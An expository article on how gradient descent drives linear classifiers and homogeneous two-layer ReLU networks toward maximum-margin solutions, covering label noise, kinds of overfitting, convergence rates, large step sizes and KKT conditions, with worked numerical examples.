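# Margin maximisation by gradient descent in shallow neural networks, and how large-margin classifiers perform on noisy data

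## What are margins, interpolation and implicit bias?

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to every input. Machine learning produces one by repeatedly adjusting the numerical parameters of a function until its outputs agree with a training set of labelled examples. Modern neural networks usually have far more parameters than training examples, and they can fit every example even when some of the labels are wrong. Many parameter settings then fit the training set equally well but give different answers on new inputs, and the training algorithm determines which one results. Since about 2018, mathematical results have linked the outcome of gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, to the margin, which is roughly how much room the classifier leaves between its outputs and a mistake on any training example.

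### The network and its training

In binary classification each input x is a list of d numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1. The classifier computes a real number f(x) and predicts the sign of that number. The product y·f(x) is therefore positive exactly when the prediction is right. A linear classifier uses f(x) = w · x, a weighted sum of the input's entries. A two-layer network uses

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ φ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ).

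Each term of the sum is one hidden neuron. It takes a weighted sum of the input, adds a constant bⱼ (the bias term), applies a fixed function φ and multiplies the result by an output weight aⱼ. The most common φ is the ReLU, φ(q) = max(0, q), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The leaky ReLU, φ(q) = max(γq, q) with a slope γ between 0 and 1, multiplies negative numbers by γ instead. The network's width is its number of hidden neurons.

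Training lowers a loss, a number that is large when the outputs disagree with the labels. The exponential loss on one example is e^(−q) and the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−q)), where q = y·f(x). The two differ a great deal on mistakes (at q = −5 they are about 148 and 5) and hardly at all on examples the network gets comfortably right (at q = 5 both are about 0.0067). The training loss is the average over the n training examples. Gradient descent changes the vector θ of all parameters by repeated small steps downhill,

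θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ),

where L is the training loss and η the step size. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, in which θ moves along a continuous path with velocity −∇L(θ). Theorists often prefer it because it is easier to analyse.

Both losses stay above zero no matter how large q becomes. The gradient is therefore still nonzero after every training example is classified correctly, and gradient descent keeps changing the parameters.

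### The margin and the normalised margin

The margin of a classifier is the smallest value of y·f(x) over the training set. It is positive exactly when the classifier fits every label. The margin is a flawed measure of quality because scaling up a network's weights can increase it without changing any prediction. A network with two neurons and no bias terms shows this. Suppose the inputs are one-dimensional and there are two training examples, x = 2 with label +1 and x = −1 with label −1.

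| Network | f(2) | f(−1) | Margin | Squared length of θ | Normalised margin | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ(x) − φ(−x) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 0.220 |
| 2φ(2x) − 2φ(−2x) | 8 | −4 | 4 | 16 | 1/4 | 0.009 |
| φ(x) − √2 φ(−√2 x) | 2 | −2 | 2 | 6 | 1/3 | 0.127 |

The second network is the first with all four weights doubled. Every output is four times as large, because the weights double in both layers, but no output changes sign, so the predictions stay the same. The margin rises from 1 to 4, and the loss falls by a factor of more than twenty. Gradient descent can therefore keep lowering the loss by making the weights larger, which also increases the raw margin.

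The remedy is to divide the margin by a power of the length of the weights. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, call a network homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its parameters by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^L. The normalised margin is the margin divided by the L-th power of the length of θ. The two-layer network above has L = 2, even with bias terms inside the neurons. A constant added to the output would break homogeneity, because it would be multiplied by c while everything else was multiplied by c². Some analyses, including *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023), fix the output weights and train only the wⱼ, which makes L = 1.

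Doubling the weights leaves the normalised margin at 1/4, as it should. The third network reaches 1/3 by pointing θ in a different direction, with more weight on the neuron that handles the closer example. Largest normalised margin also means smallest weights: rescale the first and third networks until each has margin exactly 1, and their squared lengths become 4 and 3. For this reason the literature usually writes margin maximisation as a minimisation,

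minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

For a linear classifier with weights w, the normalised margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training point. A network's normalised margin is harder to picture. All three networks in the table switch from −1 to +1 at x = 0, so they are the same classifier, yet their normalised margins differ. Vardi's (2022) survey, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, distinguishes margins in predictor space, for linear models, from margins in parameter space, for networks.

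### Why so many solutions fit

Interpolation means classifying every training example according to its given label, wrong labels included. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on any n distinct inputs of dimension d. In the proof, all neurons share one weight vector, which projects the inputs onto distinct points on a line. The biases are set so that one new neuron switches on just before each point. Its output weight can then set the output at that point without changing the outputs at earlier points. The shared weight vector accounts for d of the weights, and the biases and output weights account for the other 2n. In deeper networks, about √n parameters are enough, up to logarithmic factors, when the inputs are not too close together and their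 dimension is fixed. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (Yang and Yang, 2026) recovers this bound and extends it to networks with adjustable width and depth.

These statements concern which weights exist, not whether training finds them. Zhang and colleagues tested the latter by replacing the labels of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones. A network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons and about 1.2 million parameters fitted 99.3% of the 50,000 random labels, but its test accuracy was 10.6%, about chance. On the true labels, the same network fitted all the training data and reached 50.5% test accuracy. A larger convolutional network fitted 100% of both the random and the true labels, with test accuracies of about 10% and 86% respectively.

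So zero training error is almost no guide to test error. If a large enough network is trained to fit both the training set and the test inputs with wrong labels, it fits the original training set perfectly and gets every test input wrong. Gradient descent on correctly labelled data does not find such solutions, though the loss does not rule them out. A training algorithm's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well, without an explicit penalty. The simplest case is a linear model trained with squared error from zero weights. Zhang and colleagues show that every step adds a multiple of some training input, so the weights stay in the span of the training inputs, and the only exact fit in that span is the one with the smallest norm of all exact fits.

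### Wrong labels and three kinds of overfitting

In this literature, label noise means that each training label is flipped independently with probability p < 1/2, called the noise rate. A classifier that interpolates has fitted the flipped labels too. To assess the effect, theorists measure the clean test error, which is the probability that the classifier's prediction on a fresh input differs from the label that input would have without noise. If the clean error is E, the error against fresh noisy labels is p + (1 − 2p)E, which is at least p even for a perfect classifier.

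The one-nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new input the label of the closest training example, is the standard first example. It interpolates because each training example is its own nearest neighbour. As the training set grows, the nearest neighbour of a new input moves arbitrarily close to it and will almost always share its clean label. The rule then errs only if noise flipped that neighbour's label, so its clean error tends to the flip probability p. Its error against noisy labels tends to 2p(1 − p), a limit that goes back to Cover and Hart in 1967. With p = 0.2, a vote among the three nearest neighbours would lower the clean error from 0.2 to about 0.10, because at least two of the three labels must be wrong for the vote to err. However, the voting rule no longer interpolates, because two correctly labelled neighbours can outvote a flipped training point.

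Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, sorted overfitting into three kinds by clean test error. As the training set grows, the error tends to zero if overfitting is benign, to a value strictly between zero and one half if it is tempered, and to one half, the error of a coin toss, if it is catastrophic. One-nearest-neighbour is tempered. Fitting a curve to noisy data in one dimension illustrates all three kinds. Joining neighbouring points with straight segments is tempered, and a polynomial that passes through every point is catastrophic. The benign case is a weighted average of all the training values, with weights that grow without bound as the distance to a training point goes to zero. This curve follows the true function except for a narrow spike at each noisy point.

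Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting all describe a method's behaviour in a limit. Mallinar and colleagues let the number of examples grow while the input dimension stays fixed. Many proofs of benign overfitting also let the dimension grow, fast enough to exceed the number of examples. The same method can therefore be classified differently under the two conventions.

Interpolators trained on the same number of examples can differ widely in accuracy. In a small experiment in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, Nikolaou (2026) trained five on 4,096 examples of a task with 10 to 20% of labels flipped and sixteen irrelevant input features. All five had a training error of 0.001. Their excess error, meaning error above the best any classifier could achieve, was 0.005 for a random forest, 0.125 for one-nearest-neighbour and 0.131 for a full-depth decision tree. The lowest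 excess error, 0.001, came from a contrived rule that looks up memorised labels on training inputs and takes a smoothed vote everywhere else.

### Two separate questions

Does gradient descent lead to solutions with a large normalised margin, and do such solutions have low clean test error when some training labels are wrong? There is substantial theory on the first question. For linear classifiers, the direction of the weights converges to the maximum-margin direction. For homogeneous networks, the result is weaker: the direction converges to a point that meets the first-order (KKT) conditions for maximising the margin.

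Maximising the margin does not resolve the problem of wrong labels, because the margin takes the training labels as given. The constraint yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 applies to a flipped example just as it does to a correct one. Lyu and Li point out that in fully connected ReLU networks the normalised margin is a lower bound on the distance from a training example to the decision boundary. They count this as a benefit because small disturbances of the input then cannot change the prediction. Around a flipped example, however, the same bound is harmful because the network is guaranteed to misclassify a whole ball of inputs.

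A small norm may not protect against such damage, even though it is a kind of simplicity. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue that the classical case for simplicity does not carry over to low-norm models. Classical learning theory proves that a small or simple class of models generalises well. The newer explanations call an individual model simple because its norm is low, and in their view no theorem connects that property to test error. For margins this seems too strong, since theorems do bound test error by the margin, and Vardi treats them as an explanation of good generalisation for linear classifiers. But those bounds need the margin to be large, and label noise works against that: if two inputs a distance δ apart carry opposite labels, no linear classifier that fits both can have a normalised margin above δ/2. For nonlinear networks,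 Vardi calls it unclear how tight the known bounds are. A higher norm can also accompany a lower test error. When Zhang and colleagues fitted handwritten digits with a minimum-norm model, a change of preprocessing raised the norm from about 220 to 390 while halving the test error.

*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) proves a negative result for smooth functions in a fixed dimension. Simplicity here means a small norm, which measures the size of a function's derivatives. The result covers every function that fits noisy data with a norm within a constant factor of the smallest possible. Over a range of smoothness levels, the error of all these functions stays above a positive constant however many examples there are. The proof relies on many noisy points lying well apart from the others. A function with small derivatives cannot return to the truth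 immediately after passing through such a point, so it is wrong in a neighbourhood around it. More data shrinks each neighbourhood but adds noisy points, and the total error from these neighbourhoods does not vanish.

In high dimension, overfitting can instead be benign. Frei and colleagues proved this for margin-maximising leaky ReLU networks when the training inputs are nearly orthogonal, meaning that their inner products are tiny compared with their squared lengths. In *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) studied perhaps the easiest task, in which the clean label is always +1. They found tempered overfitting on one-dimensional inputs, benign overfitting in high dimension and, for some networks without bias terms, catastrophic overfitting.

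## Why does gradient descent find the maximum margin in a linear classifier?

The convergence theorem for linear classifiers trained with the logistic loss comes from Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2018), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. They assume that the training data are linearly separable, meaning that some weight vector classifies every example correctly. For any starting point and any small enough constant step size, the weights after t steps are then

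w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector with yᵢ ŵ · xᵢ ≥ 1 for every training example. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets and grows no faster than ln ln t for the exceptions. The length of w(t) therefore grows without limit, like ln t, while its direction converges to that of ŵ.

The vector ŵ also solves the hard-margin support vector machine (SVM), an older method that explicitly maximises the distance between the separating boundary and the nearest training points. Gradient descent reaches the same direction by implicit bias alone. The starting point does not affect that direction, although it does affect the limit under squared error.

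The classifier here has no constant term b. Appending a 1 to every input adds one, and the theorem still applies, but the limit then minimises ‖w‖² + b², whereas the standard SVM minimises ‖w‖² alone.

### How the exponential tail singles out the closest points

Write zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ for the signed example, the input multiplied by its label, and call w · zᵢ the score of example i. The margin is the smallest score. For the summed exponential loss, the direction of steepest descent is

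−∇L(w) = Σᵢ e^(−w · zᵢ) zᵢ,

so every step adds a positive combination of the signed examples, each weighted by e to the minus its score. This sum is never zero at finite w, because every term has a positive inner product with any separating vector. Gradient descent with small steps drives the gradient of a smooth loss towards zero, so here the weights have to grow forever.

Suppose the direction of w settles down while its length keeps growing, and compare two examples with scores 10 and 20. The lower-scoring one has e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as much weight in the gradient. When w has doubled in length, the scores are 20 and 40, and the ratio is about 485 million. In the limit, only the examples with the smallest score, called the support vectors, determine the gradient's direction. Everything added to w early on becomes negligible next to its growing length, so the limiting direction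 is a combination of support vectors with non-negative coefficients.

When the direction that gradient descent converges to is rescaled so that its smallest score is 1, it meets three conditions: every score is at least 1, the vector equals Σ αᵢzᵢ with αᵢ ≥ 0, and αᵢ is zero wherever the score exceeds 1. These are the KKT conditions of the SVM problem. For a linear classifier, that problem minimises a strictly convex function under linear constraints, so any point that meets the conditions is its unique solution, the maximum-margin classifier.

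This argument assumes that the direction converges. Soudry and colleagues prove it by substituting w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t) into the update rule. A support vector has a score of about ln t, so its weight in the gradient is about e^(−ln t) = 1/t. The term ŵ ln t grows by about ŵ/t per step. These two terms of order 1/t cancel, and what is left shrinks fast enough for its sum over all steps to be finite, so the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded.

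### A worked example

Take two training examples with signed inputs A = (3, 0) and B = (0, 1), the summed exponential loss, and gradient flow from w = 0. The loss is e^(−3w₁) + e^(−w₂), so the two coordinates evolve separately:

dw₁/dt = 3e^(−3w₁) and dw₂/dt = e^(−w₂).

Multiplying the first equation by 3e^(3w₁) shows that e^(3w₁) grows at the constant rate 9, and in the same way e^(w₂) grows at rate 1. Hence

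3w₁ = ln(1 + 9t) and w₂ = ln(1 + t).

These are also the scores of A and B.

| t | w | Normalised margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| just after 0 | direction (3, 1) | 0.316 | 2 |
| 1 | (0.77, 0.69) | 0.670 | 0.60 |
| 10 | (1.50, 2.40) | 0.847 | 0.10 |
| 100 | (2.27, 4.62) | 0.897 | 0.011 |
| 10⁶ | (5.34, 13.82) | 0.933 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10¹² | (9.94, 27.63) | 0.941 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹² |
| limit | direction (1, 3) | 0.949 | 0 |

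At the start both scores are zero, so A and B have equal weight in the gradient and w moves along A + B = (3, 1). A is the longer vector, so its score soon exceeds B's and its weight falls below B's. The weights are 1/(1 + 9t) for A and 1/(1 + t) for B, so their ratio tends to 1 : 9. The direction of motion therefore tends to (3, 0) + 9 · (0, 1) = (3, 9), or equivalently (1, 3). The SVM solution has the same direction, since the shortest w with 3w₁ ≥ 1 and w₂ ≥ 1 is (1/3, 1).

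The score of A never gets more than ln 9 ≈ 2.2 ahead of the score of B. Both scores grow like ln t, so their ratio tends to 1, but only at a rate of about 1/ln t. This is why the drift is so slow. The gap between the normalised margin and its maximum is roughly 0.21/ln t, so coming within 0.01 of the maximum takes until t ≈ 2.3 × 10⁹, and coming within 0.001 takes until about 10⁹¹.

The classifier fits both training examples at every t > 0, but its predictions on new inputs can change during training. An input at (1, −0.5) gets the label +1 at first and switches to −1 at t ≈ 78. An input at (1, −0.35) also switches to −1, but not until t ≈ 10¹⁹.

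### Losses with other tails

The relative weight of two examples in the gradient depends on the difference between their scores if the loss has an exponential tail, and on the ratio of their scores if the tail is polynomial. For example, if the loss on an example with score q is 1/(1 + q), its weight is 1/(1 + q)². An example with four times the score of another then has about one sixteenth of the other's weight, however long training lasts. In the worked example, the score of A tends to 9^(1/3) ≈ 2.08 times the score of B instead of becoming equal to it, and the normalised margin tends to 0.822 rather than 0.949.

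*Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that gradient descent reaches the maximum-margin direction for a large family of losses whose tails fall faster than any power of the score, but generally not for losses with polynomial tails. The paper extends the positive result to linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together without a ReLU between them, assuming that the loss reaches zero and the direction converges. Adding layers to these networks hardly changes the speed of convergence.

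At a fixed step size, the exponential tail gives the best rate in the family considered, with a margin gap of order 1/ln t. A lighter tail such as e^(−q²) discounts high-scoring examples more sharply, but its gradient vanishes too early, which gives the slower bound 1/√(ln t). Tails somewhat heavier than exponential keep the 1/ln t rate with worse constants.

### Why the loss is a poor guide to progress

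Training loss falls like 1/t while the gap to the maximum margin falls like 1/ln t, and Soudry and colleagues show that both rates are tight. Halving the gap requires roughly squaring the number of steps, which also squares the already tiny loss. The training curve can therefore look flat while the classifier's boundary is still moving.

The validation loss can rise without limit even while the error rate improves. If ŵ misclassifies even one validation example, the logistic loss on that example grows in proportion to ln t because the weights keep getting longer.

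Soudry and colleagues saw this pattern in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, which their theorem does not cover. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The error was already 9.1% by epoch 400, when the network still misclassified 0.07% of the training examples, so the remaining 3,600 epochs reduced it by only 0.2 percentage points. Whether the late drift helps depends on the data. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) shows that with noisy labels, training all the way to the limit can make the classifier perform worse.

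### Faster rates from growing steps

Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis*, obtained sharper rates by tracking the gradient weights instead of w. For the exponential loss, let qᵢ be example i's share of the total weight, so the shares are non-negative and sum to 1. The gradient then points along Σ qᵢzᵢ, a weighted average of the signed examples. The shortest such average has length γ, the largest normalised margin any linear classifier can reach. This is also the distance from the origin to the smallest convex region containing all the signed examples.

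In the worked example, this region is the segment between (3, 0) and (0, 1). Equal shares give the point (1.5, 0.5), at distance 1.58 from the origin. The limiting shares of 0.1 and 0.9 give (0.3, 0.9), whose distance of 0.949 is the maximum margin.

Ji and Telgarsky's key observation is that gradient descent on w is at the same time a descent method on the shares (mirror descent, which suits quantities like probabilities) and that it shortens Σ qᵢzᵢ. From this they get two rates for the exponential loss with n training examples:

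- With a constant step size, the direction of w comes within order ln n / ln t of the maximum-margin direction, for almost all datasets. This is tight in both n and t. Their hard case has one support vector and n − 1 copies of another example that is not a support vector. The copies jointly dominate the gradient early on and leave a sideways component of about ln n in w, which only the slow growth of ‖w‖ can dilute.
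- With a step size equal to one over the current average loss, the error is of order ln n / t.

They also give an explicit bound for the growing step sizes. With inputs of length at most 1 and zero initial weights, the normalised margin after t steps is at least γ − (ln n + 1)/(γt). For 1,000 examples and γ = 0.1, about 7,900 steps guarantee a margin of 0.09. With the logistic loss, the margin converges at the same ln n / t rate after an initial period.

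Dividing the gradient by the loss works because it cancels the gradient's shrinking. In the worked example, this rescales time, so that 10⁶ becomes 15.6 and the 10⁹¹ needed to come within 0.001 of the maximum margin becomes 233. Measured in the original time, the steps grow exponentially.

Nacson and colleagues had earlier proved a rate of ln t / √t with step sizes divided by both the loss and √(t + 1). They needed the extra factor because their bound on the accumulated error grows with the number of steps, while Ji and Telgarsky's stays constant. In experiments with networks, dividing the step size by the size of the gradient lowered test error from 1.91% to 1.4% on handwritten digits and from 9.90% to 6.93% on CIFAR-10. On the digits, the training loss under ordinary gradient descent had stalled, so faster fitting may explain the gain just as well as a larger margin. Ji and Telgarsky note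 that practitioners rarely use steps this aggressive.

The analysis also covers losses with polynomial tails. The shares then range over a different set, so the shortest combination changes, and the direction of w converges to that of the new combination.

### Large constant steps

All the constant-step results so far need small steps. For logistic regression with inputs of length at most 1, a step size below 8 guarantees that the loss falls at every step. With larger steps the loss may oscillate. This is close to how people usually train neural networks, in a regime known as the edge of stability.

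Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023) proved in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* that the weights converge to the maximum-margin direction at rate 1/ln t with any constant step size, even one large enough to make the loss oscillate. Their proof requires that the support vectors span the data. It splits the weight vector w into a part along the maximum-margin direction, which grows like ln t, and a perpendicular part, which stays bounded despite the oscillation.

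The logistic loss is essential here because its slope never exceeds 1 in size. With the exponential loss, a large step can overshoot into a region where the loss is very steep, so the next step overshoots further. Wu and colleagues use the signed examples (γ, 1) and (γ, −1), for which the second weight should tend to zero. With γ = 0.2, step size 4 and initial weights (0, 1), the second weight under the exponential loss goes from 1 to −8.4 to about 10,900 in two steps. Under the logistic loss it never exceeds 4 in size.

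*Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) showed that with step size η the oscillation ends within order η steps, and that t steps later the loss is of order 1/(ηt), up to logarithmic factors. With T steps in total, setting η proportional to T gives a loss of about 1/T². By contrast, on some datasets a run whose loss never rises cannot do better than order 1/T.

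Three results from 2026 tighten the bound on the length of the oscillating phase. Crawshaw and Liu (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent*, proved that for two-dimensional data this length does not depend on the step size η once η is large. In two dimensions, the weights can oscillate only along the line perpendicular to the maximum-margin direction, which makes them easy to follow. Crawshaw and Liu conjectured that the length is also independent of large η in every other dimension.

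Wen, Wen and Teng (2026) disproved the conjecture in *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression*. For a fixed number n of examples in d dimensions and a small enough margin, the worst-case length grows like (ln η)^k, where k is the smaller of n − 2 and d − 2. The delay comes from examples whose weight in the gradient is almost zero. Updates from the other examples can lower such an example's score until it affects the gradient again, and this can happen about ln η times for each additional interacting example.

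Gong and Li (2026), in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, independently found an upper bound of the form (ln η)^p in any dimension, where p depends on the margin and the rank of the data. A step size of 1/ε therefore reaches loss ε in a number of steps polynomial in ln(1/ε). This gain may not appear at practical step sizes, because with p = 10, and ignoring constants, (ln η)^p is smaller than η only when η exceeds about 3 × 10¹⁵.

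*Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) proves that the loss can also decrease quickly without oscillating, at an exponential rate, under a simple schedule of increasing step sizes.

However, gradient descent with large steps can reach a very small loss while the normalised margin is still small. In the worked example, with the average logistic loss and a step size of 100, both training examples have equal weight at w = 0, so the first step moves w to (75, 25). The scores are then 225 and 25 and the loss is about 7 × 10⁻¹², but the normalised margin is only 0.316. Later steps barely change the weights because the gradient is almost zero. Raising w₂ from 25 to 26 takes about 2.5 billion steps and increases the margin to 0.33. Small steps would reach the same loss with a margin of about 0.94.

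In both cases the margin converges to the maximum, as the 2023 theorem requires, but with the large step it cannot get there in practice. The same difficulty prevented Wu, Bartlett and colleagues from proving in general that their accelerated runs have a good margin, and they left the question open. A loss of 1/η guarantees scores of only about ln(η/n), while the length of the weight vector may be of order η, so the margin guaranteed by the loss alone shrinks towards zero as η grows.

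## What happens to the margin of a two-layer network after it fits the data?

For a linear classifier, every gradient step adds a combination of the same fixed vectors, the signed examples. In a two-layer network, the gradient of the output on an example depends on the current output weights and on which neurons are active, so it changes during training. The margin-maximisation problem is also no longer convex. Lyu and Li proved that much of the linear result still holds. Once the loss is low enough, a slightly smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases under gradient flow, and the direction of the weights approaches points that satisfy the KKT conditions of the margin-maximisation problem.

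### What the theorem assumes

Write qᵢ = yᵢ f(xᵢ) for the score of example i, q_min for the smallest score (the margin), ρ for the length of the parameter vector θ, and S for the training loss summed, not averaged, over the n examples. The theorem has four assumptions:

- The network is homogeneous of some order L > 0, such as a two-layer ReLU network with both layers trained (L = 2) or only the hidden layer (L = 1).
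- For a fixed input, the output is a locally Lipschitz function of the parameters, so it has no jumps or infinitely steep places, and it obeys a chain rule along the training path. ReLU networks qualify despite their kinks.
- The loss has an exponential tail, as the exponential and logistic losses do.
- At some time t₀, S is below a threshold, which is 1 for the exponential loss and ln 2 for the logistic loss.

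Below the threshold, the network must classify every training example correctly, because a single misclassified example has a logistic loss of at least ln 2 and so keeps S at or above ln 2. For the average logistic loss the threshold is ln 2 / n, and a network with perfect training accuracy can still be above it. If 1,000 examples all have score 1, the accuracy is 100% but the average loss is 0.313, far above the threshold of about 0.0007. The scores would have to rise to about 7.3 before the theorem applied.

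The theorem does not guarantee that the network will fit the data. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, trained two-layer networks with 16 hidden neurons to distinguish handwritten 3s from 5s. The network fitted the data in 23 of 30 runs. In the other seven, all the hidden neurons became inactive, and training could not reactivate them because inactive ReLU neurons receive no gradient.

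Wrong labels change none of the four assumptions. The labels enter only through the products yᵢ f(xᵢ), so the theorem holds for flipped or even random labels as long as training fits them. Lyu and Li cite the random-label experiments of Zhang and colleagues as evidence that the threshold is realistic. With noisy labels, training may take longer to reach the threshold and the final margin may be smaller, but the smoothed margin still grows. Flipped examples count toward that margin in the same way as the others.

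### The smoothed margin

The normalised margin q_min/ρ^L can fall for a while during training. Suppose one example has the smallest score and a hundred others have scores slightly above it. Together, the hundred have far more weight in the gradient, and they can turn θ in a direction that lowers the normalised score of the one. Lyu and Li therefore follow a quantity that depends on all the examples. For the exponential loss it is

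smoothed margin = ln(1/S) / ρ^L.

For the logistic loss, ln(1/S) becomes −ln(e^S − 1), the score at which a single example would have loss S.

The smoothed margin stays close to the normalised one. The sum S lies between e^(−q_min) and n e^(−q_min), because e^(−q_min) is the largest of its n terms. Hence ln(1/S) lies between q_min − ln n and q_min, and the smoothed margin is below the normalised margin by at most ln n / ρ^L, which tends to zero as the weights grow.

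### Why the smoothed margin never decreases

Under gradient flow on the exponential loss, the parameters move with velocity

dθ/dt = Σᵢ e^(−qᵢ) ∇qᵢ.

Lyu and Li split this velocity into a radial part of size v, which points along θ and changes its length, and a tangential part of size u, which is perpendicular to θ and changes its direction.

Homogeneity controls the radial part. Differentiating qᵢ(cθ) = c^L qᵢ(θ) with respect to c at c = 1 gives θ · ∇qᵢ = L qᵢ, an identity known as Euler's theorem. Therefore

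ρv = θ · dθ/dt = L Σᵢ e^(−qᵢ) qᵢ ≥ L S ln(1/S),

because every score is at least q_min, which in turn is at least ln(1/S). The right-hand side is positive when S < 1, so after t₀ the parameter vector keeps getting longer.

The loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed, v² + u². The relative growth rate of ln(1/S), meaning its rate of change divided by its size, is then

(v² + u²) / (S ln(1/S)) ≥ L(v² + u²)/(ρv) = Lv/ρ + Lu²/(ρv).

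The relative growth rate of ρ^L is Lv/ρ. Subtracting it leaves at least Lu²/(ρv) for the smoothed margin, and this is never negative.

The part of the motion that lengthens θ without turning it does not change the normalised margin, but it narrows the gap between that margin and the smoothed margin. The part that turns θ at a fixed length lowers the loss, and at a fixed length a lower loss means a larger smoothed margin. The smoothed margin can therefore stay constant only while the direction of θ does not change.

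*Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) gives a shorter proof without the split. It needs only the inequality that θ · dθ/dt is at most the length of θ times the speed. A similar inequality holds for other ways of measuring length, so the argument also works for other steepest-descent methods, each with its own notion of margin.

### A worked example with both layers trained

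Take again the two training examples x = 2 with label +1 and x = −1 with label −1, and start from the network φ(x) − φ(−x). Let gradient flow on the summed exponential loss train all four weights. Each neuron is active on only one of the two examples, and its input weight and output weight stay equal. The scores q₁ (for x = 2) and q₂ (for x = −1) then evolve separately,

dq₁/dt = 4q₁ e^(−q₁) and dq₂/dt = 2q₂ e^(−q₂),

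and the squared length of θ is q₁ + 2q₂. The loss starts at 0.503, below the threshold of 1, so the theorem applies from the beginning.

| t | q₁ | q₂ | Squared length of θ | Normalised margin | Smoothed margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.250 | 0.172 |
| 1 | 2.85 | 1.69 | 6.2 | 0.272 | 0.228 |
| 10 | 5.15 | 4.16 | 13.5 | 0.309 | 0.285 |
| 100 | 7.90 | 7.06 | 22.0 | 0.321 | 0.304 |
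| 10⁶ | 18.03 | 17.30 | 52.6 | 0.329 | 0.321 |
| limit | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | 0.333 | 0.333 |

At the start, the example at x = 2 has twice the score of the other because it lies twice as far from zero. As in the linear case, the example with the lower score has more weight in the gradient. The difference between the scores tends to ln 2, and their ratio tends to 1. The direction of θ approaches that of φ(x) − √2 φ(−√2 x), whose normalised margin is 1/3. The final approach is again slow, with the normalised margin falling short of 1/3 by roughly 0.08/ln t. It comes within 0.001 of 1/3 only after t exceeds 10³¹.

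### The four KKT conditions

The KKT conditions refer to margin maximisation written as a minimisation: make ½‖θ‖² as small as possible subject to qᵢ(θ) ≥ 1 for every i. A point θ meets them if there are numbers λ₁, …, λₙ, one per example, such that:

1. qᵢ(θ) ≥ 1 for every i. The network fits every label with a margin of at least 1.
2. λᵢ ≥ 0 for every i. No example has a negative multiplier.
3. θ = Σᵢ λᵢ ∇qᵢ(θ). The parameter vector is a combination of the gradients of the scores.
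4. λᵢ = 0 whenever qᵢ(θ) > 1. Only the examples with the smallest score, the support vectors, appear in the combination.

The KKT conditions mean that, to first order, no small change to θ can reduce its norm while keeping every score at 1 or more. The best solution always satisfies these conditions, but a KKT point of a network, unlike that of a linear classifier, may not be globally or even locally optimal.

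In the worked example, rescaling the limit to margin 1 gives weights of 1/√2 in the first neuron and −1 in the second. The conditions then hold with λ₁ = 1/2 and λ₂ = 1. These multipliers are in the same ratio as the limiting gradient weights, because e^(−q₁)/e^(−q₂) tends to 1/2 when the score difference q₁ − q₂ tends to ln 2.

For a two-layer network without bias terms, the third condition can be written out neuron by neuron:

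wⱼ = aⱼ Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ φ′(wⱼ · xᵢ) xᵢ and aⱼ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ φ(wⱼ · xᵢ).

In a ReLU network, each hidden neuron's weight vector is thus a linear combination of the support vectors on which that neuron is active. Taking the inner product of the first equation with wⱼ and substituting the second gives ‖wⱼ‖² = aⱼ², so each neuron's input and output weights have the same norm. If training leaves the output weights fixed, only the first equation applies. A support vector with a flipped label enters these sums like any other, with the sign of its flipped label.

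ReLU has no derivative at zero, and there the conditions allow any value of φ′ between 0 and 1. This matters for the network f(x) = φ(wx + b) + φ(−wx + b) + g, which Nguyen and colleagues also analysed on three one-dimensional examples, labelled +1 at x = ±1 and −1 at x = 0. No linear classifier fits these labels. The output weights stay at 1, so L = 1 and the added constant g does not break homogeneity. If |w| > |b| throughout training, the direction of (|w|, b, g) converges to (2, 0, −1)/√5. This corresponds, up to scale, to the function 2|x| − 1, which changes sign at |x| = 1/2, halfway between the classes.

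In that limit both neurons switch on exactly at the middle example. The gradient of that example's score is (0, 0, −1) when the neurons are off and (0, −2, −1) when they are on. Neither gradient satisfies the third condition, but a mixture of two thirds of the first and one third of the second does, with a multiplier of 3 for the middle example and 1 for each outer one. Gradient descent produces this mixture because b fluctuates around zero, which keeps switching the neurons on and off.

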